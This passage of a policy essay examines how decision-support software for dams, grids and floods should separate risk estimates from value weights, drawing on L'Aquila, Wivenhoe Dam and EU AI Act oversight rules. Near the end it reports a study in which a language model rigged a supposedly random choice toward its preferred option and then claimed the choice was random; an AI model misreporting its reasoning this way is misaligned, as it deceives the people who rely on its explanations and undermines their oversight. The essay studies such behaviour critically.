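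Green and Chen interpret the sharper response to risk as a sign that it crowded out other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty. Decisions that look inconsistent can reflect real differences between cases, as when a judge releases a parent with young children and detains someone else who poses the same risk. But the profiles in the experiment listed details such as age, race, the alleged offence and past arrests, and did not mention children or jobs, so participants had few good reasons to treat defendants with the same risk differently. More consistent decisions are therefore a plausible benefit of the tool in this setting, although the racial gap also widened.

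In the loan results, by contrast, participants demanded a lower risk but responded to differences in risk about as sharply as before, so they became stricter without becoming clearly more consistent. Even perfect consistency would not justify the threshold, because a tool that led every manager to evacuate at 0.1% would make their decisions consistent but far too cautious for most of them.

A utility could test which effect its own software has by repeating the experiment with its staff. Each person would state an action threshold in advance, then decide on a set of past or invented cases with or without the model's estimate. A separate group would give probabilities for the same cases. Detecting a change as large as the one for loan applicants at 30% risk would take about 180 decisions in each group if they were independent, and somewhat more in practice because one person's decisions tend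 to be similar. A few dozen operators could make that many decisions in a day of training.

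## Setting limits on the decision support

Software that gives the emergency manager a figure or a recommendation can also change how she weighs deaths against costs. Before using such a system, the county can settle who decides on protective action, when to make the value judgements, and how far the software may go beyond estimating risk towards taking action. The clearest lessons come from an earthquake and a flood, neither of which involved AI.

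### Who decides: the L'Aquila earthquake

From January 2009, small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A local laboratory technician used radon gas measurements to predict larger ones, and at least two of his predictions were false alarms. The public was worried, so Italy's Civil Protection Department convened the government's scientific advisers on 31 March. They concluded that a series of small earthquakes could not be considered a "sure precursor" of a strong one, according to *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011). Before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had told a television interviewer that there was no danger. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at night and killed 309 people.

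The scientists' conclusion was true, but it included no probability. Thomas Jordan, who later chaired an international commission on the subject, wrote with a colleague that most seismologists would agree that the danger was higher in those weeks than in a quiet week. Nobody gave the public a forecast showing this increase.

The phrase "no danger" also contained an unstated value judgement. A risk can be too small to justify evacuating a city but large enough to justify a cheaper measure. Suppose seismologists had estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that an earthquake would kill 300 people in the coming week. The average toll is 0.3 deaths, worth about $4.3 million at the US value of a statistical life. Housing 70,000 residents elsewhere for a week at $50 a day each would cost $24.5 million, so a government using that value would not evacuate the city. But if the 5,000 people in the weakest buildings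 bear two-thirds of the risk, moving only them would cost $1.75 million and save 0.2 lives on average, worth $2.8 million. Officials who are told only that there is no danger have no reason to look for that option.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter, according to an editor's note to *Lessons of L’Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013). The prosecution argued that they had wrongly reassured residents, some of whom would otherwise have spent the night outdoors. It did not claim that they should have predicted the earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two, and Italy's highest court upheld that ruling in 2015. The courts ultimately blamed the reassurance on the official who had given it. But the scientists' convictions had stood for two years, and an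 adviser who fears prosecution for underestimating risks has a reason to exaggerate them.

The Italian government had meanwhile asked Jordan's commission how it should use earthquake forecasts. The commission advised publishing short-term probabilities regularly and setting the thresholds for each level of alert in advance, based on costs and benefits where feasible. Members of the commission later wrote that scientific information about future earthquakes should be "developed independently of its applications to risk assessment and mitigation", according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. This requires that nobody adjust the probability to suit the decision, but it doesn't require a separate agency for the seismologists, an arrangement that the National Research Council's committee had rejected for chemicals in 1983.

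California had tried something similar a few weeks before the L'Aquila earthquake. In March 2009, a swarm of more than 50 small earthquakes struck near the southern end of the San Andreas Fault. Within hours of the largest one, a council of experts met by telephone and put the chance of a major earthquake over the next several days at between 1% and 5%. The council passed this estimate to the state's emergency agency, whose alert levels have thresholds at 5% and 25%. No major earthquake followed.

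The council only estimated the risk, but Jordan and colleagues found the procedure slow and inconsistent. The advisory took a full day to reach the agency's field offices. A weaker earthquake in the same area in 2001 had led to a formal public advisory, but the 2009 earthquake did not. Separating estimates from decisions is of limited use if nobody has decided how to respond to each estimate.

### When values are set: Wivenhoe Dam

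Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, stores drinking water and holds back floods. During the 2011 flood, its engineers worked from a manual, revised in 2009, that ranked their aims. Preventing the dam from failing came first, keeping water out of urban areas second, and keeping low-lying bridges open last. This ranking was a set of value judgements, written as a priority rule before the flood.

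On 2 January 2011 the engineers declared an earlier flood event over, with the lake 10 centimetres above its normal full level. Torrential rain followed and was heaviest from 9 to 11 January. By 11 January the engineers had to release large volumes of water to stop the dam from overtopping, while tributaries below it were flooding. Homes and businesses flooded across Brisbane and neighbouring Ipswich. Releases from the dam made up between 39% and 51% of the peak flow measured just above the city.

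A sports shop sued on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses, and in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the trial judge in the NSW Supreme Court found the four engineers negligent. The manual required them to use rainfall forecasts when choosing a strategy, and to put the safety of the dam and the city ahead of keeping rural bridges open. He found that they had done neither properly. He called these "systemic failures" to apply a manual that the engineers themselves had drafted, not mistakes made in the heat of the moment. He assigned half of the liability to Seqwater, the state-owned company that runs the dam.

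Seqwater won its appeal. In *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), three judges of the NSW Court of Appeal held that Queensland law gives public authorities extra protection, making them liable only if their conduct was so unreasonable that no authority in their position could properly have considered it reasonable. The judges agreed that the engineers had to take forecasts into account. But they held that the manual did not create legally enforceable standards, so departing from it was not in itself a breach. *Seqwater decision to be reviewed for potential High Court appeal* (Neilson, 2021) puts the compensation bill at almost A$900 million. The ruling relieved Seqwater of its share, but the other two defendants had already settled.

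Much of the appeal concerned how the engineers should predict the lake's rise, which determined their choice of strategy. The manual left room for argument about whether to count the water they were already releasing. Suppose a stricter strategy begins at a predicted level of 68.5 metres. The lake is at 67.5 metres, the forecast rain would add 1.5 metres, and current releases would lower it by 0.8 metres. If the engineers ignore the releases, they predict 69.0 metres and must switch to the stricter strategy. If they count the releases, they predict 68.2 metres and can keep their current strategy. The trial judge thought the manual required them to ignore the releases, but the appeal judges disagreed.

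Two programmers could therefore have turned the same manual into software that recommended different releases, while both believed they had followed its priorities. An order of priorities also needs thresholds. "City before bridges" does not specify how likely a city flood must be before the engineers close a bridge. A rule that closed bridges at a one-in-a-million chance would keep them closed for most of the wet season. Before officials approve such a rule, they should see what it would have done in past and simulated floods.

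### Aid triggered by a forecast

Humanitarian agencies use a simpler kind of advance rule. Donors agree on a forecast threshold, a sum of money and what it will pay for, and the fund pays out when the forecast crosses the threshold. In July 2020 the United Nations released $5.2 million in this way for people along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. Preparations began when a ten-day forecast showed a more than 50% chance of a severe flood, and the fund paid out when a five-day forecast predicted a river level well above the official danger level.

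*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared families who received cash early with similar families who did not. The families with cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Under the usual system, agencies appeal for money after a disaster, and much of it arrives after families have sold their animals or borrowed at high interest.

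Giving out cash before a flood does little harm if the forecast is wrong, because a poor family benefits from the money even if the river stays low. The threshold for acting is a/(a + b), where a is the harm from acting needlessly and b is the harm from failing to act before a flood, so a small a justifies acting at a low probability. The limited size of the fund is a reason to set the threshold higher, since money spent on a false alarm in July is not available in August. The donors can debate this in the dry season so that nobody has to do so while the water is rising.

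The main objection to fixed rules is that they fit unforeseen cases badly. A trigger based on the river's level does not help a village flooded by a cloudburst. The Wivenhoe manual ranked bridges last, which would be wrong if a bridge carried the only road out of a hospital. A rule can allow for such cases by naming someone who may depart from it, provided they record their reasons at the time and answer for them afterwards. The appeal judges in the Wivenhoe case left engineers similar room for professional judgement. But a rule that is easier to depart from gives residents less protection from an official who finds it inconvenient.

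### How far the software may go

A system can stop at any of five steps between an estimate and an action. The table uses the figures for the dam, with a life valued at $14.2 million.

| Step | Output for the dam | Value judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | A 2% chance of a breach before noon on Thursday | How to define failure |
| Consequence profile | Expected deaths, costs and nights away from home for each option | Which effects to list |
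| Ranking under stated weights | "At $14.2 million per life, with no weight on trust or nights away: evacuate, post a crew, stay" | The weights, shown beside the result |
| Recommendation | "Evacuate" | The weights and a risk attitude, often hidden |
| Action | The software sends the evacuation order | The same, plus permission to impose them |

The ranking and the recommendation can rest on the same arithmetic, but a manager who reads the ranking can see what it assumes and disagree. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) makes a similar distinction for organisations in general, between predicting, evaluating something against a criterion, judging which grounds matter, and authorising action. A machine may make the first two easier without making the others easier.

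How far the decision support should go depends largely on how much time people have. The county will take years to choose and build a permanent repair for the dam, so the software can give the council consequence profiles and show how the ranking of repair options changes under several sets of weights. The council can then debate the weights.

With hours to decide, the manager needs the probability, the profiles and one ranking under weights the county approved beforehand. She can check a ranking of three options in a few minutes. A utility with thousands of power lines can use a ranking to find the difficult cases and spend its officers' time on those.

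Some protective actions must happen faster than a person can decide. When a tree falls on a power line, a protective relay detects the fault and trips a circuit breaker to cut the current, usually in less than a tenth of a second. If a grid suddenly loses too much generation, other relays disconnect whole districts to keep the rest supplied. Engineers and regulators chose those districts in advance, often sparing the lines that supply hospitals, so the relays carry out a value judgement that people have already made. Engineers can also test the relays' simple rules against the faults they are meant to handle. A learned controller that picked the districts itself would be much harder to test, and nobody would have approved its choice.

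The hardest cases last seconds or minutes. The Iberian blackout spread in about 90 seconds, which was too fast for people to confer but slow enough for software to do more than trip a switch. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, describes "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has narrow permissions, limited connections, human approval for some steps, and a way to reverse what it has done. This suits a grid, where operators can often reconnect a district within minutes, better than a spillway, where they cannot recover the water they release. Software should have less freedom to take irreversible actions, even small ones.

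### Building the limits into the system

These limits depend on details that the county has to specify when it buys the software. *Procurement as Policy*, a law article on how governments acquire machine learning, recommends "contestable design", which exposes the settings that contain value judgements and keeps people involved as the system changes.

The software should not give a probability outside the conditions in which its estimates are valid. For the dam, that means whenever the reservoir is above 212 metres. A tired official might take a blank screen as good news, so staff need a planned response, such as sending a crew and calling an engineer. They also need early warning that the software will not give an estimate. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an assistant for grid operators that raises an alarm in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low, so that people have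 time to take over.

Inside the valid range, the display should show how easily the ranking could change, rather than only "evacuate". At $14.2 million per life, evacuating ranks above posting a crew only if the chance of a breach is more than about 1.9%. The estimate's interval runs from 0.5% to 6%, so posting a crew could still be the better-ranked option. The display should also give the switching value of $2.2 million for the nights away and the loss of trust.

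The weights belong in a separate file that only a named authority, such as the county council, can change. The manager can try other weights and see the results, but the software should label them as hers. To test the separation, an engineer can change every weight and run the system again. Each probability should stay exactly the same. A model whose designers built the weights into its training can still pass this test, so the county also needs to know how they trained it and whether its probabilities are calibrated.

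Model updates need the same control. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each model's purpose, testing and versions. It would also require a new official procedure for an update that amounts to changing the rule the model applies. In the dam example, if a new version estimated the risk from the same seepage at 1.8% instead of 2%, posting a crew would become the top-ranked option, although nobody had changed the weights. The county could run both versions on a set of past cases and send the update to the council if many of the rankings changed.

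The manager must be able to reject any ranking and to stop any automatic action that lasts long enough to be stopped. She should record her reason whether she accepts or rejects a ranking, because requiring a reason only for rejections would make it easier to accept a ranking than to question it.

The record should let an inquiry reconstruct the decision. For the dam it might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
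|---|---|
| Estimate | 2% before noon on Thursday, interval 0.5% to 6%, reservoir at 209 metres, model version 3.1 |
| Consequences | 6 deaths if everyone stays, 2.4 with a crew, 1.2 if everyone leaves, with the costs of each |
| Weights | $14.2 million per life, approved by the county council in March |
| Ranking | Evacuate, post a crew, stay |
| Decision | Post a crew |
| Reason | "24,000 nights away and the loss of trust matter more to us than $2.2 million" |

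If the dam fails, investigators can ask separately whether the 2% estimate was reasonable, whether the council's weights were reasonable, and whether the manager had good reason to depart from the ranking. The courts had to separate those questions after the L'Aquila earthquake, which took years.

A language model's account of its own reasoning cannot replace this record. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, to choose at random between climbing a mountain and an evening at a nightclub. The model had rated the mountain much higher. It read the time from a clock and only then decided which option an even number would mean, so the mountain won whether the number was odd or even. Models in the study rarely mentioned such biases and usually claimed the choice was random. An inquiry should be able to repeat the calculation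 without relying on the model's explanation.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. One of its examples is a system that monitors water pressure. Flood defence is not on the list. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

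The Act will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must state how accurate the system is, and the system must keep logs. These requirements cover several of the technical parts described above.

The EU AI Act does not separate risk estimates from value judgements. Its definition of AI lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as kinds of output, but the duty of oversight is broadly the same for all of them. Providers can claim an exemption for some systems that only do preparatory work, which might cover a few simple estimators. The provider also has to judge that the remaining risk is "acceptable", which is a value judgement made by the seller. An assessment of effects on fundamental rights and a right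 to an explanation of individual decisions might have made value judgements visible, but both provisions exclude this category of critical infrastructure.

In the United States, the main guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes, is voluntary. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published it in December 2025 with Australia's signals intelligence agency and partners in several other countries. It advises operators to keep people involved in important decisions and plan for safe failure, and warns that language models are almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions. That warning limits what the system may do, but on grounds of reliability and security. The guidance would still let an operator keep its value weights inside the software, as long as a person supervised the result.

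In *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, Ascher reads a US court ruling known as *Learned Societies* as a warning against handing regulatory decisions to language models. He argues that a model may be unsuitable if an agency has no practicable way to tell whether its output is accurate. Engineers can try to meet that test for a probability of failure, but not for a value weight, because there is no accurate answer to compare it with.

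The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published the newest policy paper, *Load-Bearing*, on 3 December 2026. In it, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI will gradually replace workers who run infrastructure and leave fewer chances for people to intervene in real time. They want operators to adopt safeguards before changing course becomes too expensive. Their preface presents this as a resilience problem and does not discuss who should set the weights. If they are right about staffing, rules that depend mainly on a human overseer will weaken just as operators come to need them more.

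### The person who only approves

Mikey Dickerson, founder of the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "a design failure". His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It often stopped with an unexplained error message, and operators got used to pressing a key to continue. Software faults caused six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, the operator restarted the machine several times while it was overdosing the patient.

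If an officer approves 200 automated actions a day and 1 in 10,000 is wrong, she will see an error about once every 50 days, and nobody stays alert for that long. Adding machines to check the first one helps less than it appears to. Hill cites a study of nine leading language models acting as judges, which found that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes.

A utility can reduce the officer's workload by approving routine actions in advance, auditing a sample of them, and sending her only unusual cases. But whoever defines "unusual" makes much of the decision. A filter that hid every dam with a risk below 3% would hide the one above the valley, so the council should approve the filter along with the weights. For the few cases that reach the officer, the display should make her choose between options and give a reason, because a single "approve" button encourages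 the habit that Dickerson describes.

### The cost of delay

Careful procedures take time, and people may die because of the delay. If the 2% risk is spread evenly over 48 hours, each hour that everyone stays at home adds about 0.12 deaths on average compared with having already evacuated. At $14.2 million per life, that is $1.7 million an hour. The difference between evacuating and posting a crew was $2.2 million, so an hour and a half of debate about which is better could cost more than choosing the worse one.

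The manager can avoid most of this by sending a crew to the dam at once, which is cheap and reversible, and then considering the evacuation. With the crew there, an hour's delay leads to about 0.05 expected deaths, valued at $650,000. Deciding the weights in advance saves more time, because she then has to discuss only the facts of that night.

Setting weights in advance can also be slow. Caputo describes a recent change to the US standard for fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years and drew 700,000 public comments. A council that needed three years for every revision would soon be using outdated values. It could adopt a formula that updates the value of a life each year for prices and incomes, as the US Department of Transportation does, and hold a full debate only when someone proposes to change the method.

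When events move too fast for people to respond, the harm from delay is decisive, and insisting on human approval would be reckless. The case for letting software act is much weaker when the delay occurs because an agency has cut its staff and could hire more.

### "Values laundering" and the well-aligned system

The strongest objection to these limits is that a good enough system would weigh outcomes better than officials do. Officials have to win elections, and they can be inconsistent from one day to the next. A system that reliably pursued what the public would want on reflection would not have to win elections and could treat every valley alike. Many small counties also have no risk analyst, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) says that AI advice can improve poor decisions and help people who cannot get expert advice.

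Caputo accepts part of this. He expects AI to make government easier to understand and oversee, and he thinks its decisions would need less oversight if it were truly aligned with the public good. But he distinguishes routine cases and technical rules from choices that depend on values, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions. If an AI system appears to resolve such a choice without human participation, he calls this "values laundering", because it makes a disputed value judgement look like a neutral calculation. For these choices, he wants AI to identify the trade-offs and who would gain or lose, and democratic institutions to decide.

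His argument is partly about legitimacy, and it would hold even if the system's weights were excellent. Residents who think the county undervalues their lives can vote against the council, but they have no such remedy against a developer in another state. If hundreds of counties bought the same model, its weights would become a national policy that no legislature had passed. *The social consequences of AI delegation* warns of this kind of influence, in which a few developers nudge the values of a whole population.

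Floods and blackouts cannot show what a life is worth, so the available way to test whether a system's weights match the public's values is to compare them with what the public accepts after debate. A county that has held that debate can enter the results itself. Current language models give little reason to skip the debate, because their implied weights shift with the task.

None of this proves that officials weigh outcomes well. Someone who cares only about results could accept every point about legitimacy and still prefer the machine if it saved more lives. The limits described here may sometimes lead to deaths that the machine would have prevented, and their defenders should admit it. As a compromise, the system could propose weights, or show that the county spends ten times as much to save a life on one road as on another. The council would then vote on any change. The public would get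 much of the benefit of a better adviser and could still reject its advice.

Removing the software would not end values laundering either. Caputo notes that scholars have made the same complaint about scientific advice to governments. An engineer who tells the manager that the dam is "safe" has also decided for her how much risk the valley's residents should bear, so the county should require its engineers to provide the same separate figures.
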